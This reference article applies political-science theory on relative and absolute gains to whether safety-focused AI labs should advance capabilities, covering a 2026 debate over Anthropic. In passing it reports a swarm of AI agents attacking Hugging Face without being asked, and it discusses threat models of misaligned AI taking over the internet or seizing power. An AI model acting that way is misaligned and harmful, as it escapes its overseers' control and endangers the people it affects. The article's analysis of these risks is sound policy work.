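# Should safety-minded actors advance AI capabilities that also strengthen their rivals?

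## The decision, and the difference between relative and absolute gains

A laboratory that gives unusual weight to preventing an AI catastrophe often cannot improve its own systems without also improving its competitors' systems. Suppose its researchers find a new training method that would make its next model noticeably better. The better model would bring in money for safety research and give the laboratory more influence over government rules. But competitors would soon learn the method from a publication, a departing employee or the new model itself and copy it, and some of them test their systems less thoroughly and release them sooner. The laboratory has to decide whether to use the method.

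Political scientists have long studied the similar question of whether a state should accept a bargain that benefits both it and a rival, perhaps the rival more. Their vocabulary also applies to AI, as does a short formula from the 1980s, though it needs one addition.

Here, an advance is any contribution that makes AI systems more capable, such as a model, method, tool or published finding. The safety-minded actor may be a laboratory, a researcher or a state. A rival is a competitor that this actor expects to be less careful or to have worse aims, so not every company with a similar product is a rival.

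The choice comes up in several forms:

- Training a frontier model, that is, one that matches or exceeds the most capable AI systems in existence. Its release shows rivals that the capability is within reach, and their customers and investors start to ask for the same.
- Publishing a method. Rivals get the idea for almost nothing, but so do academics and safety researchers elsewhere.
- Selling access to a model. Rivals can be customers as well, and they can train their own models on its outputs, a technique that engineers call distillation.
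- Joining a laboratory. A researcher who takes a job at a careful company adds to what that company can build, and some of the work will probably end up in competitors' products.

These decisions differ in how easily the actor can reverse them. A company can train a model and keep it for internal use, and little may leak out for a while. Once it publishes a method, however, it can't take the method back. A researcher can resign, but former colleagues keep the knowledge the researcher contributed.

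### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating a trade agreement that would add $10 billion a year to A's income and $15 billion a year to B's. A's absolute gain is the $10 billion it receives, regardless of what B gains. A's relative gain is its own gain minus B's, which is minus $5 billion. If A considers only absolute gains, it signs. But if A fears that B will spend the extra income on its army, it has a reason to refuse, even though refusing costs it $10 billion a year.

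Both states can make absolute gains from the same agreement. Relative gains are zero-sum. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996), an article in *International Journal*, points out that B's relative gain of $5 billion is A's relative loss, and that if the two shared the benefits evenly, neither would have a relative gain. Some scholars doubt that the distinction is worth keeping. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, the political scientist Miller (2025) argues that any good important enough to fight over is divisible, so a better deal for one side is always a worse deal for the other. This describes territory well, and in AI it fits a fixed pool of customers or a scarce supply of chips. It fits a training method poorly, because a competitor can copy the method without taking it away from the laboratory that found it, and both end up with better models.

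Realists and institutionalists long disagreed about how much states care about relative gains. Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce promises or protect the weak. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave realism its modern form, concluded that an insecure state considering a bargain must ask who will gain more, and that the prospect of gains for both is not enough to reassure it. Robert Keohane, the leading institutionalist, accepted anarchy and self-interested states but still expected a good deal of cooperation. In a 1984 paper, which he revisited in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016), he argued that states could go on cooperating after the United States had lost the power to make and enforce the rules of the world economy. He and his colleagues stressed the obstacle of cheating, which they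 thought international institutions could reduce by supplying information and making promises more credible. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. He argued that even a partner that keeps every promise may gain more from the arrangement and later turn that gain into power over the other state. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, wrote that institutionalists assume states attend mainly to their absolute gains and stress the prospects for cooperation, while realists suppose states care largely about relative gains and stress the prospects for conflict. He noted that other scholars generally attributed the disagreement to such differences in assumptions, but his own explanation starts from the constraints that states face.

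Keohane later conceded, in a 1995 paper with Martin, *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, that early institutionalist work had paid too little attention to how states divide the benefits of cooperation. They proposed asking when relative gains matter instead of whether they do, and said this depends on how many major states there are and whether attack or defense has the military advantage. They also argued that institutions can ease fears of unequal gains much as they ease fears of cheating, for example by disclosing what alliance members spend on their forces.

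AI companies in the same country are not in anarchy in Waltz's sense, because courts enforce their contracts and they do not go to war with one another. In this respect, the parallel is much closer for governments and for companies in countries that regard each other as adversaries.

### Grieco's utility function

Grieco wrote down what a bargain is worth to a state that cares about both kinds of gain:

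U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and U is the value of the bargain to the state after accounting for the gap between the two gains. The coefficient k, the weight on relative position, is how much U falls for each unit by which the partner's gain exceeds the state's. When the partner gains less, the bracket is negative and the gap adds to U.

For state A in the trade example, V is 10 and W is 15, so U = 10 − 5k. With k = 1, the agreement is worth 5 to A, and A signs. With k = 3, it is worth −5, and A refuses. At k = 2, A is indifferent.

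The formula does not fix the size of k. Grieco expected k to be smaller between allies than between adversaries, but above zero even among allies. Halás, in *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains*, observes that the original debate never supplied a formula for k, and reworks the calculation of gains to account for different starting distributions of capability. The starting point can matter a good deal. If A's economy is worth $100 billion and B's $300 billion, the agreement makes A 10 percent richer and B only 5 percent richer. A has lost ground by Grieco's measure because it gained fewer dollars than B, yet B's economy has gone from 3 times the size of A's to about 2.9 times.

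One reply to the missing formula is that k depends on a state's circumstances. Miller, following later work by Powell, thinks both schools mistook an effect for a cause. States worry more about relative gains when their surroundings are more dangerous, so a theory should explain the strength of that worry rather than assume it. On this view, a laboratory's k would be high if falling behind let a reckless competitor decide how the world uses a powerful technology, and low if coming second meant only losing some sales.

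Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, made two objections to Grieco's reasoning that also apply to AI. One is that Grieco's formula is more lenient than his own words. Grieco wrote that a state will turn down or leave an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if it gives up large absolute gains by doing so. Lieshout applied the formula to a state that expects 25 units from a bargain while its partner expects 60. With k = 0.7, the value to the state is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. This is barely positive, but it means the state should accept, even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout took this as evidence that the formula misrepresents realism, and it may do so. But the formula is still a better guide to decisions than Grieco's verbal rule, because it allows a large enough absolute gain to outweigh a relative loss.

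Lieshout also objected that Grieco compared the two partners' gains with each other and neglected what would happen if the state stayed out. Lieshout wrote that a state may resent an ally that gets far more out of an alliance, but will still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction by a third state. And it will decline a bargain that favors it over its partner if it prefers things as they are. For the laboratory with the new training method, the right comparison is with what would happen if it held back, which may be quite different from the world today. If a competitor is about to discover the method independently, going ahead gives that competitor only the few months it saves by copying.

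### A test for an AI advance

To apply the formula to AI, set the actor's own gain from an advance to 1 and measure everything else against it. The rival's gain is then s, the spillover, or the rival's gain as a share of the actor's own. Putting V = 1 and W = s into Grieco's function gives

U = 1 − k(s − 1) = 1 + k(1 − s).

Grieco's function covers the harm that comes from losing ground to someone else. AI may also bring disasters that do not depend on who is ahead. A developer might lose control of a system, or a system might help a stranger to make a biological weapon, and the damage would reach the leader and the laggard alike. Call the added risk of such a disaster the shared hazard, h, and express it in the same units, so that h = 1 means the actor regards the added risk as exactly as bad as its own gain is good. The advance is worth making if

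1 + k(1 − s) > h.

The hazard term and the application to AI are this reference's own illustration. Grieco was writing about states, and neither appears in his formula.

"Gain" here means progress toward the actor's aims. For a safety-minded laboratory, this could be safety experiments that need a strong model, or influence over how governments regulate AI. A lucrative product that furthered none of its aims would not count as a gain. The rival's gain has to be put on the same scale, for instance as influence over how the technology develops. This takes judgment, because s, k and h cannot be measured directly.

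Suppose k = 2 and h = 1. If competitors copy the training method late and imperfectly, so that s = 0.4, the left side of the test is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. Subtracting the hazard leaves a net value of +1.2, so the laboratory should go ahead.

Now suppose a competitor has much more computing power. A method that makes each chip do 10 percent more useful work is worth more to a company with a million chips than to its inventor, which has a hundred thousand. Let s = 1.2. The left side falls to 1 + 2 × (−0.2) = 0.6, the net value is −0.4, and the laboratory should not pursue the method. The table adds one case with a higher hazard and one with no hazard.

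| Situation | k | s | h | 1 + k(1 − s) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival copies part of the advance | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Rival with more computing power gains more | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Rival copies part of the advance, hazard is large | 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| Rival gains more, no shared hazard | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |

The concern about relative gains applies only when s is above 1. If competitors gain less from the method than the laboratory does, the laboratory pulls ahead, and its concern for position is a reason to proceed. Even when s is above 1, the relative loss may not be decisive. With no shared hazard and k = 2, for example, the advance is worth making until s reaches 1.5. The concern about hazard applies at every value of s, even at s = 0, when nothing leaks out, because the laboratory's own system could go wrong.

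When s is below 1, a larger k makes the actor more willing to accept danger to everyone. With s = 0.4, the laboratory goes ahead at any hazard below 2.2 if k = 2, and at any hazard below 4 if k = 5. A laboratory convinced that its competitors must not win will therefore accept risks it would refuse if it cared less about winning, even if it sincerely considers itself the careful one.

The test includes only one rival. This simplification matters because Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains obstruct cooperation mainly when there are just two actors. The test also treats s and h as independent, but in practice they probably rise together, because the more of a method reaches careless developers, the more chances they have to cause a disaster. Suppose that copying raises s from 0.4 to 0.9 and that the wider spread raises h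 from 1 to 1.6. With k = 2, the net value drops from +1.2 to −0.4, the same result as when the better-equipped competitor overtook the laboratory, although here the laboratory is still ahead.

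## Three answers: lead, hold back, or advance selectively

In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly over this decision, mostly about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded the company because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, and by 2026 it was building some of the most capable AI systems in existence. Its defenders think a safety-minded laboratory should stay in front. Some of its critics think it should hold back, and others think it should advance only some kinds of AI. Each answer depends on beliefs about the spillover s, the weight on relative position k and the shared hazard h, though few people in the debate use symbols.

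### Lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the danger from AI depends on the choices its developers make. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a system to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards that its developers install and test. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, which would mean that h depends partly on the developer.

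In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it in the hands of authoritarian powers. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz's critical commentary on another of Amodei's essays, reports him as saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. His case depends heavily on this premise, because h stands for added risk. If several other companies would reach the same capability within months, a laboratory that abstains removes only the risk from its own system and from its effect on the others' speed.

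Amodei argues that a careful company can also put pressure on the rest of the industry, which he calls a race to the top. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors who want to hire them have to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk also help outsiders oversee the industry. In his main example, which comes from hiring, Amodei asks candidates who accept an offer because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.

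Amodei denies that the race to the top is an attempt to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one. It depends on spillover, since a safety practice that rivals cannot copy does not make them safer, but rivals copy capabilities too.

Amodei concedes that a company can exert some of this influence without being in the lead, but he thinks a leader does more to raise other companies' standards. In October 2026 he defended this view in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies. Calvin had listed nine things that seemed hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. In the reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective"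 when the company exerting them is at the frontier. He thought much of what Calvin criticized followed from this strategy. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as backing a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, putting strong biological safeguards on its models and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Amodei also admits a drawback of his strategy, writing in the November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension, which Anthropic has tried for six years to manage, imperfectly and with many mistakes. He believes the company's record supports the strategy overall. Checking that belief would require estimating how much sooner dangerous capabilities arrived, and how much safer rivals became, because Anthropic was competing.

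Amodei's remaining premise is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is part of why he considers a stop or pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic's policy paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms for AI. Democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of a frontier model. Anthropic credits American and allied innovation and US export controls for that lead, and thinks the task now is mostly to avoid squandering it.

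On this view, k is high when the rival is an authoritarian state. It need not be high when the rival is another American company, which Amodei hopes to bring into an agreement on common limits. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities such a lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

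Since September 2026 Amodei has combined leading with a call to slow down. Two developments persuaded him. AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over much of the internet.

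Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with employee-level access, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He adds that in a coordinated slowdown the companies would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead.

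Other supporters of leading care more about gaining time than about setting an example. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), would most like everyone, including governments, to agree to pause. Failing that, he would like the companies most concerned about alignment to pause among themselves. He also wants to keep open what he calls plan C, which *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarizes. Its author, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes the plan. Under this plan, the careful companies first widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

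Decker (2026) gives the economic reasoning in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post that carries a sponsor's message from the AI company Mechanize. Monitoring a model in training costs money, and so does delaying it when something looks risky. A company can afford both only if it has some market power and a lead over at least the trailing companies. Decker argues that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and companies would take more risks.

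Plan C works only if s is small. If rivals can copy every advance within three months, the leader never has more than three months to spend on safety, however fast it moves. The race to the top can work with more copying because it depends on what rivals learn from the leader.

### Hold back

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that the founders sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people developing advanced AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He came to worry that this belief makes compromises on safety easier to justify, because if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to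 be for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind. He counts the company's removal of its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions among the results.

He also thinks the belief distorts how Anthropic sees its rivals. The company justifies advancing AI capabilities largely by its distrust of the rivals who might otherwise lead, so it has an incentive to keep distrusting them. If it judged OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, more charitably, it would find its own acceleration harder to defend. Employees have a similar personal incentive. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse.

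A laboratory that expects to pull ahead accepts more shared hazard the higher its k is. The earlier examples took k as given, but if Zarkesh is right, a laboratory that has already chosen to lead will tend to overestimate k and then accept hazards that an unbiased estimate would have ruled out.

Zarkesh considers the effect on cooperation especially harmful, because pacing requires competitors to trust one another wherever the rules leave room for judgment. He points to OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which frontier companies normally guard closely. He sees this as an act of good faith that could lead to a shared mechanism for pacing. He also admits that OpenAI may favor such a mechanism because it would help OpenAI's competitive position, and that the figures are only a very rough indicator of the harm a model can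 cause. Still, he fears that Anthropic would struggle to accept any scheme that weakened its own competitive position. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), reports the letter's further remark that it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them, which applies to the race to the top.

Anthropic could have a motive for thinking badly of OpenAI and still be right. Zarkesh sees value in a company being competitive enough to influence the industry, and he praises Anthropic for delaying its next large training run and moving many capability researchers to safety work. But he finds Anthropic's overall effect hard to justify. He believes it sped up the race by pushing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who learned from its models through distillation.

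Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asks for more in an open letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thinks safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough.

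Bengio then rejects two arguments for racing. One is that China must not reach recursive self-improvement before the United States. The other is that a given American company must reach it before its competitors because only that company would deploy the result morally. He rejects both because he thinks neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, it matters much less who comes first. A careful company that loses control of its system doesn't protect anyone from a careless one, so k should be small and the answer should depend mainly on h.

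Besides issuing warnings, Bengio is recruiting researchers for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal to try to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. Researchers who join would still be developing AI, but of a different kind. Others have left AI companies to monitor them from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton explains why he is joining METR, an independent organization that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. He blames competition rather than any one company, saying that it pushes every frontier developer to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

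For governments, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not even in a country's own interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They begin by reconstructing their opponents' view, which has four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all the others.
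- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other state is already racing or is likely to start.

Supporters of racing add that aligned AGI would bring enormous benefits, and that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing AI down would slow their work too. On this view, two states face a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs (A's first):

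| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept the four assumptions for the sake of argument, but reply that they leave out most of the harm racing could do. A state that races sacrifices some safety for speed. They list several catastrophes that could follow, and winning the race would not protect a state from most of them. Misaligned AGI could seize power, whoever controls an aligned system could misuse it, or a state that feared losing could start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could also cause one part of society after another to fail, or people could gradually hand over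 so much to AI systems that they no longer governed themselves.

An extension of the payoff table, not taken from the paper, shows how shared hazard changes the decision. Suppose that each state that races imposes a loss of d on both. If B holds back, A gets 4 − d by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 − 2d by racing and −d by holding back. When d is below 1, A should race whatever B does. When d is between 1 and 2, A should race only if B does. When d is above 2, A should hold back even if B races. The paper's payoffs indicate only an order of preference, so the exact thresholds mean little.

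Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion is closest to the middle case. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but find that certainty implausible. They argue that a state can influence whether its opponent races, through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and if it couldn't, winning would be less valuable.

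*The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), published on November 18 ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, brought distrust of self-appointed careful leaders to a wide public. Its signers object that Anthropic is racing to be first with recursively self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that such systems could slip out of human control and put too much power in a few hands. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and they reject what they call its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

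In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that signed, called the signers a rare coalition. They include Nobel and Turing laureates, the leaders of groups that campaign for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, links Verdon to e/acc, a movement for faster technological progress. The signers all distrust Anthropic, but some do not want restraint at all. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power may welcome a rival's progress, which amounts to a negative k.

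In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), another signer, says he isn't sure whether someone may build a technology that threatens everyone's life because they can do it more safely than the competition. He is confident that whoever takes on this responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

Alexander opposes a strategy he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to keep doing it. This leaves Decker's worry that the laggards would catch up, which Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes to address with a conditional pause. A frontier company announces that it has stopped capability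 research, which it defines to suit its own teams, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If the pause does not cause others to pause, the company resumes training, having lost about as much progress as it could have made while it waited. Deciding when to resume is difficult because rivals may slow down only partly or secretly carry on, and Irving himself observes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's strategy.

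### Advance selectively

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. It then took a middle course, staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh had been at Anthropic for less than two years, so he probably learned some of this history from colleagues.

The case for that middle course borrows from Amodei. Safety researchers need strong models to study, and a company with a good product has more influence over regulators and competitors. But a company that only matches existing systems teaches its rivals little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses Amodei's own concession to argue that when Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to start a "race to the top" on safety, it induces others to join both races.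 He argues that Anthropic could raise its rivals' safety standards from second place or joint first. He also considers Anthropic's idea of the top woefully inadequate, so he values the improvement in rivals' safety less than Amodei does.

The two disagree about how much influence a company would lose by dropping from first place to second, and how much that would slow the field. Calvin's complaints included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei did not defend the comment, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

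Staying near the frontier also has difficulties. A close follower still puts pressure on the leader, which may respond by releasing models sooner. A company cannot easily aim for second place, because it does not know what its competitors are about to release. If its k is high, any sign that a reckless rival may take the lead gives it a reason to push ahead.

Other proposals distinguish between technologies rather than positions in a race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach differential technological development. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from natural hazards or from other technologies. He reasoned that even if nobody can permanently stop a lucrative technology, people can still influence which technologies arrive first. For example, a vaccine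 does more good if it is ready before someone engineers the virus than if it arrives afterward.

In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments, funders and companies. They proposed delaying technologies that increase risk and favoring three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies make a risky technology less likely to do harm. Defensive technologies limit the damage others can do with it. Substitutes, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels, offer similar benefits at lower risk. In AI, a method for detecting a model's deception would be a safety technology, and software that finds and repairs security holes before attackers exploit them would be a defensive technology. Bengio's LawZero is trying to build a substitute.

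For a protective advance, h can be negative, because the advance removes more danger than it adds. If k is 2 and h is 1, an advance is worth making only while s is below 1. If h is −0.5 instead, the limit rises to 1.75. So it can be worth giving a protective tool away even if competitors get much more use out of it. When a careless company adopts a better method of monitoring its models, everyone else benefits, and they benefit more if it copies the method completely.

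Vitalik Buterin draws on a related distinction from an older essay by Alexander. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for good and bad people, while asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, work better for good people because they can present stronger evidence. Buterin objects that plan C abandons the ideal of relying on asymmetric weapons, since anyone convinced that they are the good side can decide to accelerate and win. He sees little practical difference between the thoughtful version of that plan and the openly domineering one. A method that makes all training cheaper is close to a symmetric weapon, because it helps anyone who has the chips.

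Developers cannot always tell which kind they have. Software that finds security holes can help attackers as well as defenders, and a monitoring method that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell.

Individual researchers can be selective about which jobs they take. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced such a choice that November. At Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, Joe Carlsmith had led a team that investigated how transformative and how dangerous advanced AI might be, and had written about AI systems that seek power or scheme. At Anthropic he would help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. That work affects a model's behavior more directly than its capabilities. But people prefer a model with a good character, and revenue from customers funds more capable models. Benton,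 who worked on safety at Anthropic, decided to leave.

An actor can also share its advances conditionally, giving a rival access to a model or method only if the rival accepts restraints such as inspections or a speed limit. The researchers Stafford and Trager have analyzed a bargain of this kind between a leader and a laggard, in which the leader accepts a higher s in return for a lower h. The leader must be able to verify that the laggard keeps its side, and it has more power to enforce the bargain if it sells access month by month instead of handing over a method outright.

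Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would make advancing AI capabilities conditional on what China does. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which studies possible courses of AI development. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious, while negotiators try very hard for an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, developers should resume as slowly as they can without losing to China. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks making it very small will take many years of slowdown. Because that is much longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it probably requires an international agreement.

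None of these writers gives numbers for s, k or h. The table shows roughly what must be true of these quantities for each answer's advice to follow.

| Answer | Spillover (s) | Weight on relative position (k) | Shared hazard (h) | Use of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Safety practices spread along with capabilities; plan C also needs capabilities to spread slowly | High toward authoritarian states, lower toward companies that will accept common limits | Careful builders can make it small, and others would create much of it anyway | Raises rivals' standards or buys time for safety work |
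| Hold back | High, because pushing the frontier speeds up everyone | Lower than leaders believe, since no developer is ready to build safely | High, whoever comes first | Leaders spend it on staying ahead |
| Advance selectively | Varies by project, and is welcome for protective technologies | High enough that falling far behind would be costly | Low or negative for protective technologies, higher for general capability | Buys restraint from rivals or lets protective technologies arrive first |

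## When a rival's gain counts as a loss: the formal arguments

Amodei and Bengio disagree partly over how large k, the weight on relative position, should be. Both give reasons, but neither offers a way to determine it. In the early 1990s, two political scientists looked for one by modeling the dispute between realists and institutionalists as formal games. Duncan Snidal examined how much concern for relative gains matters as the number of competitors grows, while Robert Powell examined what a state that pulls ahead can do to its rival.

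### Two competitors

Snidal was interested in contests where winning is more important than doing well. His argument is easiest to follow with numbers, and the ones used here and in the rest of this section are this reference's own. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to share some engineering know-how with the other. Their gains, with A's first, are:

| | B shares | B withholds |
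|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the companies care only about their own gains, both will share. A gets 4 instead of 3 by sharing when B shares, and 2 instead of 1 when B withholds, and the same is true for B.

Now give each company a weight of k = 2 on relative position, using Grieco's function. Where A withholds and B shares, A gains 3 and B gains 2, so the outcome is worth 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 to A and 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 to B. The table becomes:

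| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both companies withhold and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 4. The know-how is worth as much as before, but withholding it lowers A's income by one unit and B's by two, so A gives up income to improve its position relative to B. A considers that trade worthwhile once k is above 1. If the companies cared only about position, one side's gain would always equal the other's loss, and no agreement could benefit both.

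Snidal accepted that, with two actors, this gives realists an important reason to treat international anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. He also found that relative gains matter much less if the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, both companies still share whenever k is below 1.

Cooperation is more fragile in a game that starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Take the racing game from the previous section, in which a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round, both race even when k = 0. If they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to race forever after the other's first breach, and this deters a breach if they care enough about the future. Let δ be the value of a gain in the next round as a share of the same gain today. With k = 0, a breach brings 4 now and 2 in each later round, while holding back brings 3 in every round, so the states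 hold back as long as δ is at least 0.5. With k = 2, racing alone is worth 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. The required δ rises to 0.9, so only very patient states can keep the agreement.

### More than two competitors

Now suppose that other companies take no part in the exchange of know-how, and that A compares its own gain with the average gain of its rivals. With two rivals, B and C, withholding still lowers A's gain by one unit and B's by two, so the rivals' average falls by one. A is worse off, and its position relative to that average is unchanged. With four rivals, the average falls by only half a unit, so A's relative position worsens too. In both cases, no value of k, however large, makes withholding worthwhile.

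The repeated racing game changes more gradually. With k = 2 and every agreement still between two states, these are the least patient states that could keep one:

| Number of rivals | Smallest δ that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| Very many | 0.50 |

When the states have very many rivals, they behave as if they did not care about relative gains. Two competitors that make a deal both move ahead of everyone outside it, so even a competitor that cares only about its rank has a reason to make deals. Snidal concluded that relative gains could not support the realist case against cooperation in general. They might still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate the system.

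Grieco objected in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), a published exchange, that Snidal's assumptions had allowed him to avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Snidal's central result was that relative gains have less effect as the number of states grows. He replied with an additional proof meant to show that this result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco questioned.

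The examples above rest on two assumptions that can be relaxed. The first is that both companies gain equally when they share, whereas realists worry about partners that gain more. The first section's trade agreement gives A $10 billion a year and B $15 billion, and A refuses it when k = 3. If we add a single outsider that gains nothing, the average rival gains only 7.5. The agreement is then worth 10 + 3 × 2.5 = 17.5 to A, so A accepts it. The number of competitors still matters a great deal when the gains are unequal.

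The second assumption, that A worries equally about every rival, is harder to drop. Grieco expected k to be larger toward adversaries than toward allies, and a plain average leaves this out. If B accounts for more than about 89 percent of A's concern, A refuses the trade agreement however many other states exist. A laboratory that fears one reckless company and is indifferent to the rest is therefore in something close to a two-player game, and counting the companies in the industry will mislead it.

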